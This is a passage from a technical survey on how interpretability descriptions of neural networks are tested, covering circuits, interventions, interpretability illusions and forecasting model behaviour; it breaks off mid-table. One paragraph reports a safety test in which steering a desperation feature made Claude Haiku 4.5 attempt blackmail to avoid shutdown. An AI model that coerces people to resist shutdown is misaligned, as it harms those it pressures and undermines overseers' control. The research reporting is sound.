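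*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that entrants in a competition based on MIB have since improved on these results. They found better circuits by combining several methods and by filtering out components whose contributions were unstable. Nonlinear methods substantially improved the search for variables, but a more flexible method can also more easily find a match that reveals little about the network.

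A circuit can score well on faithfulness and still include parts it doesn't need. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* uses statistical tests to check whether each of six published circuits preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to the circuit, and whether the circuit is as small as possible. For two of the six, removing 20% of the connections made little difference to how well the circuit approximated the model, so those descriptions were longer than necessary.

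### What to measure in text and images

The addition network outputs a number, so the result is easy to check. But a generative model can express the same answer in many ways, and the right way to measure the result depends on what the description predicts.

If the prediction concerns a choice between two tokens, researchers usually measure the difference between their logits. In the sentence about the apple, this is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A difference of 3 means the model gives "Mary" about 20 times the probability of "John", since $e^3 \approx 20$. Swapping the information about who is giving the apple should make the difference negative. An intervention that raises both logits equally leaves the difference unchanged, which is useful for studying how the model chooses between the names. But the difference also doesn't show whether an intervention has made some third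 word the most likely continuation.

If the description predicts no change at all, as in causal scrubbing, it is better to compare the complete next-token distributions. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)},$$

where $p$ is the original distribution and $q$ the one after the intervention. It is zero only if the two are identical. It does not show which words became more likely, so a large divergence is weak support for a description that predicted one particular change.

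An intervention's effect on longer text is harder to measure because each token affects the ones that follow. Researchers can keep a passage fixed and add up the effects on its tokens, as *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* does when it calculates how much a concept contributed to a passage. This gives an exact number, but the altered model might never have written that passage. To find out what it would write, researchers have to generate text with it and classify the results.

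In *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, Goyal, Daumé and colleagues group a model's responses into classes of behaviour. To study refusals by Llama-3.1-8B, they estimated the probability of a refusal from stock phrases such as "I am sorry" and "I cannot", and divided the prompts into three classes by that probability. This method needs few resources and is easy to repeat, but it would miss a refusal phrased in other words and could mistake an expression of sympathy for a refusal.

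Once responses are grouped into classes, a description can predict whether an intervention will move a response from one class to another. Goyal and colleagues imagine a model that predicts from a short biography whether a person earns a six-figure salary. The model's answer is yes for lawyers and no for painters, but for accountants it depends on gender. According to this description, swapping the model's representation of gender should change the answer for an accountant but not for a lawyer or a painter. A test on accountants alone would not check whether the answers for lawyers and painters stay the same.

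Some predictions are about the content of a response, for example that it will become more polite or stop giving medical advice. People or another language model have to judge the responses. The judge should not know which responses came from the altered model, and should apply the same written criteria to all of them. Judges also have biases. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* had people and a language model rate how well topic labels fitted passages of text, and people's ratings were about 0.4 points higher on a five-point scale. A constant bias like this cancels out if the same judge rates the responses from both versions of the model. Because models choose tokens partly at random, researchers also need several responses to each prompt from the unaltered model, to see how much the ratings vary without an intervention.

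Comparing images pixel by pixel is rarely helpful, because moving a dog slightly to the left changes thousands of pixels but not what the picture shows. To test the description of a feature as representing snow, a researcher can generate pairs of images from the same prompt and the same random starting point, ablating the feature in one image of each pair. If the description is right, judges should find less snow in the altered images and no consistent change in anything else. They need to check for other changes because an intervention that ruined the whole picture would also remove the snow.

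### Models built for the test

Some researchers instead train models to have the structure that these tests look for. The Stanford post describes interchange intervention training, in which the swaps become part of the training data. The addition network would learn to output 9 for (1,3,5), and 14 for the same input when a chosen unit's activation is replaced with its activation from (4,5,6). This training pushes the network towards the proposed algorithm, though researchers still need to check the result on other swaps.

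*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* builds a prediction into the architecture. Its model, Steerling-8B, has an extra module between the transformer and the output layer. The module splits the final vector into contributions from concepts with names, concepts without names, and a residual $\varepsilon$ for whatever is left. The logit of token $y$ is then a sum:

$$\ell_y = \sum_i k_i\, K_i^\top W_y + \sum_j u_j\, U_j^\top W_y + \varepsilon^\top W_y.$$

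Here $k_i$ is the strength of a named concept and $K_i$ is its vector. The symbols $u_j$ and $U_j$ are the equivalents for unnamed concepts, and $W_y$ is the output layer's vector for token $y$. If someone changes the strength of concept $i$ from $k_i$ to $k_i'$ and keeps everything else fixed, the predicted change is

$$\hat\Delta \ell_y = (k_i' - k_i)\, K_i^\top W_y.$$

Suppose a concept has strength 0.8 and $K_i^\top W_y$ is 2.5. Setting the strength to zero should lower the logit by 2.0, and halving it should lower the logit by 1.0. Because the final step is a sum, the predicted and observed changes match exactly, and the model meets the paper's agreement condition with a tolerance of $\xi = 0$.

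That is a much more precise prediction than anyone can make about most parts of an ordinary language model, but the precision comes from arithmetic. The residual is defined as whatever the concepts leave out, so the sum would be just as exact if the concept vectors were random. Passing the agreement test therefore does not show that a concept's name is right or that the concepts matter much to the output. The paper warns that if the residual contributes most of the output, the decomposition can be exact but "practically vacuous".

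The paper's full definition of inherent interpretability therefore adds four conditions. The variables must be part of the computation that produces the output. Interventions must stay within the range of states that occurred in training. The names must describe the variables accurately, and the variables must account for at least a stated share of the prediction.

Concept names are the hardest to guarantee. The paper gives the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender. The formula would correctly predict how changing the concept affects each logit, but the label would not explain why words related to gender became less likely. In a small study of the concept library, people saw words typical of a concept and rated how well different names fitted them. The library's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names that other people had suggested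 and 2.72 or less for plausible wrong names. This is good evidence that the library's names make sense to people, but it does not show that Steerling's vectors contain only what their names describe.

The paper's measure of the share of the prediction adds the contributions of named and unnamed concepts, so a model could score well while relying mostly on concepts that nobody has described. The exact formula also covers only the last step of the computation, so it does not explain how the transformer arrived at a concept strength of 0.8. The paper limits its guarantee to particular questions about the output, not every neuron and attention head.

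The drawbacks of this design appear modest. The module makes up 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters, and the drop in performance did not grow as training compute increased a thousandfold. Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much compute.

*Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models* argues that a model needs more than one readable layer. It proposes several readable checkpoints between input and output, each of which people can inspect and change before the model acts. The computation between checkpoints can remain opaque. In its example, a customer-service system handles a refund request and has a checkpoint for the refund amount. That checkpoint reveals a wrong amount, but only earlier checkpoints could reveal whether the system misread the order or misapplied the refund policy.

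The proposal would make only part of the model readable because its author believes that making all of it readable would greatly reduce the number of concepts it can represent. That argument depends on superposition, and the recent work on neurons has weakened it. A fully readable model would also be difficult to build. Existing systems of this kind mostly handle narrow tasks, and nobody has a set of symbols that covers everything a general-purpose language model can discuss.

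The proposal contains no experiments, so it is unclear how well these checkpoints would work in a large model. A simple test would be to change the refund at the checkpoint from $50 to $20. The system should then pay $20 and tell the customer so. If it still pays $50, the checkpoint is only a readable label, and the refund amount is set elsewhere in the system.

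## Whether a description predicts behaviour on new inputs

Most of the tests described so far involve changing something inside a model, using inputs much like those that suggested the description. A description can also predict what an unaltered model will do on unfamiliar inputs. The account of the induction circuit predicts the effects of internal changes, and also predicts that an unaltered model will complete repeated sequences of random tokens.

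Safety work needs predictions about unfamiliar inputs because nobody can test a model on every request. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) compares this goal to engineering tolerances, the stated limits within which an instrument works reliably. A developer who had similar limits for a language model could say in advance where it is likely to fail.

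*Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training, warns that a description checked only on the data that suggested it can create an illusion of understanding. The paper recommends testing descriptions on inputs where the proposed mechanism would still work but shortcuts that could produce the same answers would fail.

### A neuron with two descriptions

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (May 2026) argues that a claim about a model's internals should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A claim is falsifiable if some test could prove it wrong, which helps engineers fix known faults. It is reproducible if repeated runs and small changes to the inputs give the same result, which helps auditors find bad reasoning behind plausible answers. It is predictive if it states what will happen under conditions nobody has tried, which helps developers find failures before users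 do.

The paper's example of gender in translation shows why a description has to be predictive. A model translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish as "El doctor perdió un estetoscopio", and has to choose a gender that the English doesn't give. Suppose a researcher finds a neuron that makes the model choose the masculine "el". In the imagined training data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, so the neuron could represent either doctors or men. If it represents doctors, the model is inferring gender from profession. If it represents men, the neuron itself isn't biased, but an earlier part of the model must have assumed that this doctor was a man.

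No test on the training data can separate these descriptions. Ablation doesn't help, because both predict that "el" will become less likely. They differ only on sentences that break the link between profession and gender:

| What the neuron represents | "The doctor lost her stethoscope" | "The nurse lost his stethoscope" |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | active | inactive |
| Men | inactive | active |
| Anyone who is a doctor or a man | active | active |
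| Only male doctors | inactive | inactive |

The paper's own extra sentence, "The doctor is the man", would not distinguish between the four descriptions, since they all predict that the neuron will be active. But the paper is right that falsifiability and reproducibility are necessary but not sufficient for acting on a description.

It also rates four families of methods, and none meets all three standards. It rates probes as reproducible, and possibly falsifiable and predictive. Sparse autoencoders fail on reproducibility, partly because their features depend on the data used to find them. In one case it cites, a refusal feature found in chat data did not carry over to web text. Concept bottleneck models, which base their outputs on expert-labelled concepts, are falsifiable but not predictive. Attention patterns fail on all three. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and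 Li and colleagues' experiment is evidence against the rating for attention patterns.

### Forecasting which rule a model has learned

Li and colleagues trained 270 small transformers to label strings of parentheses as valid or invalid. Let $o(j)$ and $c(j)$ be the numbers of opening and closing parentheses among the first $j$ symbols of a string of length $n$. Two rules fit the training data equally well:

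- The counting rule accepts a string if $o(n) = c(n)$.
- The nesting rule also requires $o(j) \ge c(j)$ at every position, so that no parenthesis closes before one has opened.

Both rules accept `(())` and reject `()))`. They differ on strings such as `())(`, which has two of each symbol but closes one too early. The training data contained no such strings, so a model could score perfectly with either rule.

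The models had one to three layers and two or four attention heads per layer, and they differed in random seed and weight decay, a training penalty on large weights. All reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. Li and colleagues then tested them on 1,000 strings where the rules disagree. Sixty-six models followed the counting rule on every string, and 28 followed the nesting rule on at least 90% of them. Eighteen one-layer models used a cruder rule and accepted any string that began with an opening parenthesis. They can't have relied on this rule for familiar strings, because it would have given many wrong answers, so their high accuracy on those strings didn't reveal it.

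To predict which rule a model would follow, the researchers looked only at its attention on familiar strings. They marked as a violation every position where more parentheses had been closed than opened. Then they looked for attention heads that, at the end of the string, consistently gave violations more attention than other positions, or consistently gave them less. If a head did this on at least 80% of the strings that contained both kinds of position, they called it a hierarchical head and predicted that the model would follow the nesting rule.

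Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head followed the nesting rule on most of the new strings. The forecast missed 32% of the models that followed this rule, some of which may have applied it using nearly uniform attention.

Li and colleagues also tested predictors on held-out models. They scored each predictor by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen nesting model above a randomly chosen model of another kind, so guessing scores 0.5.

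| What the predictor used | Other models with the same training settings available | Whole training setting held out |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, number of heads and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The training settings alone gave the best forecast when similar models were available for comparison. For an unfamiliar combination of depth and weight decay, forecasts based on the settings were little better than guessing, but forecasts based on the model's attention were still moderately good.

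The researchers repeated the experiment with 79 larger models that turn statements into questions. For example, "My dog does like the ravens that do dance" becomes "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" The training sentences fit both moving the first auxiliary verb to the front and moving the main clause's auxiliary, so a model could learn either rule. The rules give different questions for a sentence like "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", which only the main-clause rule turns into "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?"

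Here the sign was a head that attended to the main clause's auxiliary on familiar sentences. Of the 59 models with such a head, 76% followed the main-clause rule on new sentences, and 85% of all the models that followed the rule had one. These figures imply that about 67% of the 79 models followed the rule, so predicting that every model would follow it would have been right about that often, and the sign did only slightly better.

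### A sign that is not the mechanism

Li and colleagues then tested whether these heads produce the behaviour they predict. They made every head in the parenthesis models attend equally to all earlier tokens, which removes only the attention patterns. Models with heads that attended to violations followed the nesting rule less often, as expected. But models with another type of hierarchical head, called sign-matching, followed it more often. A sign-matching head attends to violations if the string ends on one, and otherwise to the other positions. These heads were interfering with the nesting rule, even though they were more common in models that followed it.

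This reversal appeared when the researchers classified heads by their behaviour on the new strings. When they instead used behaviour on familiar strings, as they had for the forecast, ablating either type of head tended to weaken the nesting rule. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings attended to violations on the new ones instead.

The question task is a simpler example of something that helps predict behaviour but isn't the mechanism behind it. The heads found on familiar sentences helped predict the models' behaviour, but ablating them changed the average result on new sentences by less than one percentage point.

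This is a problem for a definition that requires predictions about interventions. "Models with this head usually follow the nesting rule" is a short, clear and testable statement about internals, and it can help researchers anticipate behaviour. But it doesn't predict the effect of removing the head, and the obvious guess can be wrong. Li and colleagues defend such statements by comparing them with correlational studies in genetics, which have linked red hair to painkiller tolerance. They take an instrumentalist position, judging a theory by its predictions without requiring that the things it refers to exist.

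The requirement is still worth keeping for practical reasons. Li and colleagues could find their signs because they could check how hundreds of models behaved on new strings. A company with one new frontier model can't do that. A sign can also mislead anyone who wants to change the model. For example, removing the sign-matching heads to weaken the nesting rule would have strengthened it.

The internal causes of a model's behaviour may also predict it more reliably than other signs when the inputs change. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested this by predicting whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer questions correctly. In one task, the model had to say whether an item's price fell between two limits. Correct answers depend on intermediate results, such as whether the price is above the lower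 limit, and earlier work had found where the model stores these results.

To judge the model's answer to a new question, the researchers copied one of these stored results from that question into the model's runs on familiar questions. If the answers changed as the algorithm implies, the model had probably computed that result properly, and its answer to the new question was probably right. Replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign lowered the model's accuracy from 96% to 91%. On a balanced set of right and wrong answers to the lira questions, this method scored 0.86 on the same scale as above, compared with 0.63 for the model's own confidence.

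Across ten such changes in five tasks, the method gave the best predictions in eight, and its average score was 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods. It helped less where researchers knew little about the mechanism. On familiar questions from MMLU, a broad exam benchmark, it predicted no better than the model's confidence did. It also requires running the model on each new question, so it can flag a doubtful answer but can't identify in advance which kinds of question the model will answer badly.

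Locations in the model that did better in interchange tests were generally better predictors of whether its answer would be correct. But some activations in early layers passed the interchange tests almost perfectly and still predicted errors poorly, probably because the model computes them properly whether or not its final answer is right.

Failing an intervention test on familiar inputs is also weak evidence against a description. In the parenthesis models, flattening all attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by an average of 0.6% but had large effects on new strings. The two effects were weakly correlated (0.24). Li and colleagues suggest that backup circuits may compensate on familiar inputs but become unreliable on others.

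It therefore makes sense to require intervention tests, including on unfamiliar inputs, for any description that claims to explain how a model produces a behaviour. A statement that only links an internal pattern to later behaviour can be a useful warning, but it isn't an interpretation in the strict sense. Current evaluation standards put little emphasis on new inputs. Barez and colleagues propose five dimensions for judging interpretability methods, none of which is prediction on unfamiliar inputs. The closest is stability, which includes checking whether an effect survives paraphrasing.

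### Forecasting which features will steer

The effect of an intervention can be hard to predict, because features that look alike may have different effects. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) give an example in *Circuits Updates*, a collection of preliminary results from Anthropic, using the question "What is the color of grass?" Two features were active on the word "green" in similar contexts, and both directly raised the logits of tokens related to green. Inhibiting one changed the model's answer to "Red", while inhibiting the other had no effect.

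The researchers ranked each feature's connections to later features by their weights and by how often the connected features are active together. The feature that changed the answer connected to features for naming colours, including one that makes the model say "green". The ineffective feature connected mostly to features for hex codes, the numbers that stand for colours in web pages, which suggested that it should matter for a different question. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green and inhibited this feature, the answer changed from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue, so the description correctly predicted the effect of an intervention on a new input.

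To test the idea more widely, Goel and colleagues assembled ten groups of three to five similar features. In each group, inhibiting exactly one feature changed the model's answer to a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates from most to least likely to have this effect, and varied the order in which it received them. The score was

$$\frac{\text{rank of the correct feature} - 1}{\text{number of candidates} - 1},$$

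so a perfect ranking scores 0 and random guessing averages 0.5.

Opus scored 0.457, close to guessing, when given only the text that activated each feature most strongly. Adding the tokens that each feature directly promotes improved the score only to 0.446. Adding the downstream connections instead gave 0.381, and using all three kinds of information gave 0.355. In a group of five, a score of 0.355 puts the correct feature at an average position of about 2.4, compared with 3 for guessing. The connections carry useful information, but the gain is modest and the test used only ten groups, so these forecasts can't yet be relied on.

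Goel and colleagues also tried the method on a safety test in which an AI assistant learns that someone plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually recognises the test and refuses to take part. Of several features related to desperation, only one connected to features for acting on desperation, while the others concerned discussing it. Only that one made the model attempt blackmail when strengthened. This is a single case, but it shows how downstream connections could help an auditor decide which features to examine first.

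Steering can also change behaviours that nobody intended to change. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) reports that researchers can often forecast these side effects using only the original model. Its method predicts their direction and relative order, but not their size. For finding the largest side effects, it was less useful than knowing which behaviours are generally sensitive to steering.

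### Forecasting failures before they happen

A description of how a model succeeds may be of little use for predicting when it fails. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested circuits for choosing the name that completes a sentence, such as one in which John gives Mary an apple. GPT-2 Small chose the wrong name in 884 of 100,000 sentences. When everything outside the circuit was set to its average, four circuits matched between 97.3% and 99.5% of the model's correct choices, but only 11.4% to 41.7% of its errors.

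One of these circuits, which researchers had worked out by hand, had a faithfulness score of 0.956 but matched only 15% of the model's errors. The task has two possible answers, so the circuit chose the right name in the other 85% of cases. Anyone who used the circuit to predict the model's behaviour would have expected the model to succeed on most of the sentences where it fails.

On a science exam, a circuit with 1% of Gemma-2's connections matched 80.3% of the model's correct answers but only 54.4% of its errors. The model had answered 38% of the examples used to find the circuit incorrectly, so the rarity of errors does not fully explain the difference. The model's lower confidence in its wrong answers explains part of it, because a small change can more easily reverse a close decision. When Zhang and colleagues compared right and wrong answers that the model had chosen by similar margins,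 several such gaps shrank, but others remained.

The researchers also recovered many of the missing errors by adding 63 combinations of attention heads and positions to the handmade circuit. This raised its match with the model's errors from 14% to 75% on fresh sentences, and lowered its match with correct answers by only 0.41 percentage points. Part of the missing mechanism involved the object in the sentence. When the researchers replaced the circuit's information about the object with information from the word "snack", the circuit chose the right name in 107 of the 137 newly matched errors. They don't know which property of the objects matters, so they can't write new sentences and predict which ones the model will get wrong.

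Descriptions of a model's internals have rarely predicted a failure before anyone had observed it. The clearest case from 2026 is a study by Gurnee and colleagues of how a model performs a counting task. According to Li and colleagues, Gurnee's team inspected the model's attention patterns, predicted a specific failure, and constructed a visual illusion that confirmed the prediction. In an earlier case, researchers explained grokking in small networks as a competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one. Barez and colleagues report that this explanation predicted "ungrokking", in which a network loses a general rule it had learned, and that experiments confirmed it.

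Barez and colleagues also cite 2026 studies that forecast the results of fine-tuning. In one, features associated with a model's persona predicted whether fine-tuning on a narrow task would make it misbehave more broadly. In another, signals available before fine-tuning predicted how well aligned the resulting model would be. But they say nearly all the evidence that internal changes give early warning of new behaviour is retrospective. Researchers usually study a mechanism after it has formed, find a measure that tracks it, and apply that measure to saved copies of the model from earlier in training. This shows that a warning sign existed, but not that anyone would have recognised it in time.

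Some methods instead look for signs of failure while a model processes a particular input. *FailSAE* (2026), for example, uses sparse autoencoder features to predict when models that process both images and text will make mistakes. Such methods could catch errors during use, but they don't list likely failures before deployment.

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that comes closer to testing predictions made in advance. Each entry receives an olympiad-level mathematics problem, a model that solves it correctly and a type of change to the problem, such as different numbers. The entry must predict whether the model will still succeed on most of the changed versions. Thirty problems remain private for the final test.

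In the organisers' trials for the AIMO Interpretability Challenge, a probe on the activations of one 8-billion-parameter model was right 58% of the time, with a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. A method based on the model's confidence was right 69% of the time, with a margin of about 10 points. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the probe was barely distinguishable from chance. The competition ranks entries only by accuracy, so the winner may not be able to explain its forecasts. According to the Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* page, submissions closed on October 25, 2026, and the workshop is scheduled for December 11.

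## Why a description can pass its tests and still be wrong

A correct prediction supports a description only if a wrong description would probably have failed the same test. Researchers have found several ways that wrong descriptions pass. Sometimes an intervention used in the test produces the result by putting the network in a state it never otherwise reaches. Other tests are so easy that many incompatible descriptions pass them, or even a network with random weights does.

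### A swap that opens an unused path

An interchange intervention uses activations from a real input, which seems to keep the network in familiar territory. But researchers often swap only one direction of an activation and leave the rest alone, and the resulting mixture may not match any input. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can mislead, using a network with three hidden units that copies a number $x$ to its output. The hidden units hold $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is

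$$y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3.$$

The third unit alone determines the output. The first unit is disconnected, because it varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but is always zero.

Suppose a researcher claims that the input is stored along the direction $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, halfway between the first two units. To test this, the researcher runs the network on 1 and swaps in the value along $v$ from a run on 5:

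1. The hidden activations on the two inputs are $(1, 0, 1)$ and $(5, 0, 5)$.
2. Measured along $v$, they differ by $4/\sqrt{2}$.
3. Adding that much of $v$ to the first activation gives $(1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1)$.
4. The output is now $2 \cdot 2 + 1 = 5$.

The output changes from 1 to 5, as the claim predicts, although the third unit is still 1. The extra 4 comes from the second unit, which is never 2 in normal operation. If the researcher instead replaces the first two units completely, the hidden activation becomes $(5, 0, 1)$ and the output stays at 1.

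The MLP layers of a transformer have plenty of room for such directions. In GPT-2 Small, the second matrix of each MLP turns 3,072 neuron activations into 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of the activation space have no effect on anything that follows. Makelov and colleagues looked for misleading directions in the task about Mary and John, where the right answer is the name that appears only once. According to earlier work, heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and later heads use this signal to find and copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads but contributes very little.

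The researchers used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find one direction in this MLP and one in the residual stream that seemed to carry the signal. They then swapped activations between sentences that differed only in the order of the names. The table shows how much the logit difference between the right and wrong names fell. A fall of more than 100% means the wrong name now has the higher logit on average.

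| What the researchers swapped | Fall in logit difference | Answers reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole layer-8 MLP | −8% | 0% |
| The direction found in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without the part that the copying heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

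Swapping the MLP direction removes nearly half of the model's preference for the right name, but swapping the whole MLP slightly strengthens that preference. Most of the direction's effect also depends on a component of it that cannot affect the output on its own. The residual-stream direction passes both checks. The test sentences used new names, objects and templates, so overfitting does not explain the MLP result. The team also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

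These results could also mean that the MLP contains two directions that both carry the signal and normally cancel out, and that the swap separated them. Makelov and colleagues can't rule this out, but they consider it unlikely. Their argument implies that nearly every MLP between two communicating components contains such a direction, and it would be odd if all of those layers took part in every task. They recommend searching in the residual stream, which every earlier contribution at that position has to pass through.

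They found the same effect with facts. In GPT-2 XL, a swap along one MLP direction could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but not once they removed the disconnected part. They also showed that a well-known method of editing facts, which makes a small permanent change to an MLP's second matrix, is nearly equivalent to such an intervention in layers 20 to 35. This may explain the earlier finding that these edits succeed even in layers where the fact does not seem to be stored. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence of where a model stores a fact.

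### The dispute over the illusion

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed DAS, agree that such directions will be common but reject the word "illusion". They argue that real inputs cause variation in directions that have no effect on later layers, so even a good direction will usually have a disconnected part.

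Wu and colleagues' counterexample is the third unit of the toy network, which everyone agrees carries the input. Its direction is $(0, 0, 1)$, and removing the disconnected part leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. A swap with this vector gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the check seems to reject a correct description, but only because the vector's length is less than 1. Makelov and colleagues rescale the vector to length 1, and the swap then gives 5. Rescaling therefore fixes the problem in this example, although Wu and colleagues state that it makes the problem worse.

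The toy network doesn't support the check either, because with rescaling the misleading direction $v$ also passes. The network has only one output, so only one direction in its hidden layer matters, and removing the disconnected part of $v$ or of the third unit leaves a vector along that direction. In GPT-2 Small, where 768 dimensions matter, the check can at least distinguish some directions.

Wu and colleagues also find the evidence from real models weak. They read a 4.2% reversal rate as a failure to find anything, since their own work with DAS has reached about 85%. They add that the logit difference can halve without changing the model's behaviour, for example if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, and argue that several components usually share a signal, so three with effects of this size could together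 reverse the answer. The objection is stronger for the experiments on facts, because Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts, so it may only make the model return the other answer.

The two groups largely agree on the measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they got about 70% reversals in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. The groups disagree about whether a partial effect reveals anything about how the model works. If the layer-8 MLP carries the position of the names, swapping the whole MLP should also weaken the right answer. The swap doesn't, which is a good reason to reject the idea that the MLP carries this information, whatever the effect is called.

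Later work has shown that the problem is more general but has not solved it. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that a variety of common interventions push activations outside their natural range. This is harmless for some claims, for instance if the activations move only in directions that later layers ignore, but it can also activate hidden pathways. The paper partly remedies this by training the intervention to stay close to natural activations, but so far this works only in simple settings, and it suppresses harmless departures as well as harmful ones. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that in a real network nobody knows which interventions succeed for the right reason, so a method that tries to sort them can't be checked against known answers.

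### Ablations that hide a component's role

Swapping a direction can make an idle component look important. Ablation can hide a component's importance if the rest of the network makes up for the loss. The output then barely changes, and a false description of the component as irrelevant passes its test.

*The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers knocked out one attention layer in a language model recalling facts, another increased its effect and partly compensated. This surprised the researchers, because nobody removes layers in normal use, so the spare capacity seems wasted. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) extended the finding to individual attention heads and to the full range of training text. Self-repair occurs in many later layers of different models, though it is noisy and incomplete, and its size varies from head to head. It is especially a problem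 for testing because it can shrink the measured effect of heads that other methods rank as critical.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) proposes that much of this apparent repair is the loss of an opposing effect that was present before the ablation. Suppose a head raises the logit of the right answer by 3, and a later neuron that responds to the head lowers it by 1. Ablating the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by 2 rather than 3, as if something had repaired a third of the damage. The paper tests this account in four instruction-tuned models from different families and in GPT-2 Small's circuit for the name task. It also treats setting a component to zero, to its average or to its activation on another input as different doses of one intervention, which would help explain why the choice of ablation affects the result.

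The two accounts suggest different precautions. If other components really do compensate for an ablated one, researchers have to record how they change, as *The Hydra Effect* recommends, or ablate whole groups at once. Testing every group quickly becomes unmanageable, because GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads already form 10,296 pairs. If the opposition exists before ablation, researchers can look for it in the intact model.

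### Many descriptions of one network

Two incompatible descriptions can pass the same tests even when the interventions cause no side effects. The neuron that could stand for doctors or for men was an invented example. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted real cases in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* by training networks small enough to be searched exhaustively for rival descriptions.

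Their main example is XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. A network can compute it in several ways. It might check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Or it might check for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first", and accept either. Both methods produce the same outputs through different intermediate results.

The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. The researchers began with the method used in most circuit research, finding a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour and then working out what its components do. They found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network deleted. On average, the neurons in each circuit could be interpreted as logic gates in 535.8 different ways, all consistent with the activations, which gave 45,543 descriptions of the network in total.

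Next they started from an algorithm and searched for neurons that implement it, as researchers do when testing for causal abstraction. They tried only two of the 56 XOR algorithms that would fit in such a network. Both passed every interchange intervention, and together the two algorithms fitted the network in 159 different ways.

Larger networks had more descriptions that passed the tests. As the width of the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to about 910,000 with the circuit method and from 8 to about 3,700 with the algorithm method. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had only one algorithm in one place, and none had only one circuit with one interpretation. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of descriptions, perhaps because less of the network was idle, but the number stopped falling at about four gates.

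These counts are not estimates for language models. XOR has only four distinct inputs, so it rules out few descriptions, and many of the circuits must overlap heavily. A task with thousands of varied inputs would rule out far more. But the totals are too low even for these networks, because the researchers left out the largest circuits. They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. The full network has at least that many if its earlier layers contain any valid circuit.

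Méloux and colleagues ask whether a unique description is necessary. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulation of mechanics, which posit different basic quantities but yield the same predictions. If two descriptions of a network agreed about every input and every intervention, the choice between them would matter little. But researchers test only some interventions, and descriptions that agree on those may differ on the rest. For example, someone who wants to disable a dangerous behaviour might ablate one circuit that can produce it and leave another intact.

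Choosing the simplest description did not solve the problem in these experiments, because no single one stood out as the simplest. The researchers also doubt that one extra node is enough reason to reject an entirely different explanation. They suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring a causal justification for every component a description leaves out.

### Maps that can match anything

The map from activations to an algorithm's variables can also mislead. DAS uses a rotation, which is a linear map. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this, and a more flexible map could find variables that the network stores in a more complicated form. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if any reversible map is allowed, almost any algorithm matches almost any network. Their theorem rests on five assumptions:

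- The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
- Every layer keeps different inputs distinct, so that no information about the input is lost.
- At every layer, some activation exists that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to pair with the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The first two assumptions make it possible in principle to tell from an activation exactly which input the network received. A flexible enough map can then work roughly like a lookup table. It identifies the inputs involved in a swap, finds the output that the algorithm requires, and supplies an activation that makes the network produce it. The swap succeeds every time, but the map has performed the computation that the description attributes to the network.

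A proof that such maps exist doesn't show that anyone could find them, so Sutter and colleagues trained some. They used the task with two pairs of shapes, with lists of numbers in place of the shapes, and compared three kinds of map in a three-layer network:

| Map | What it assumes about the network | Agreement with the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
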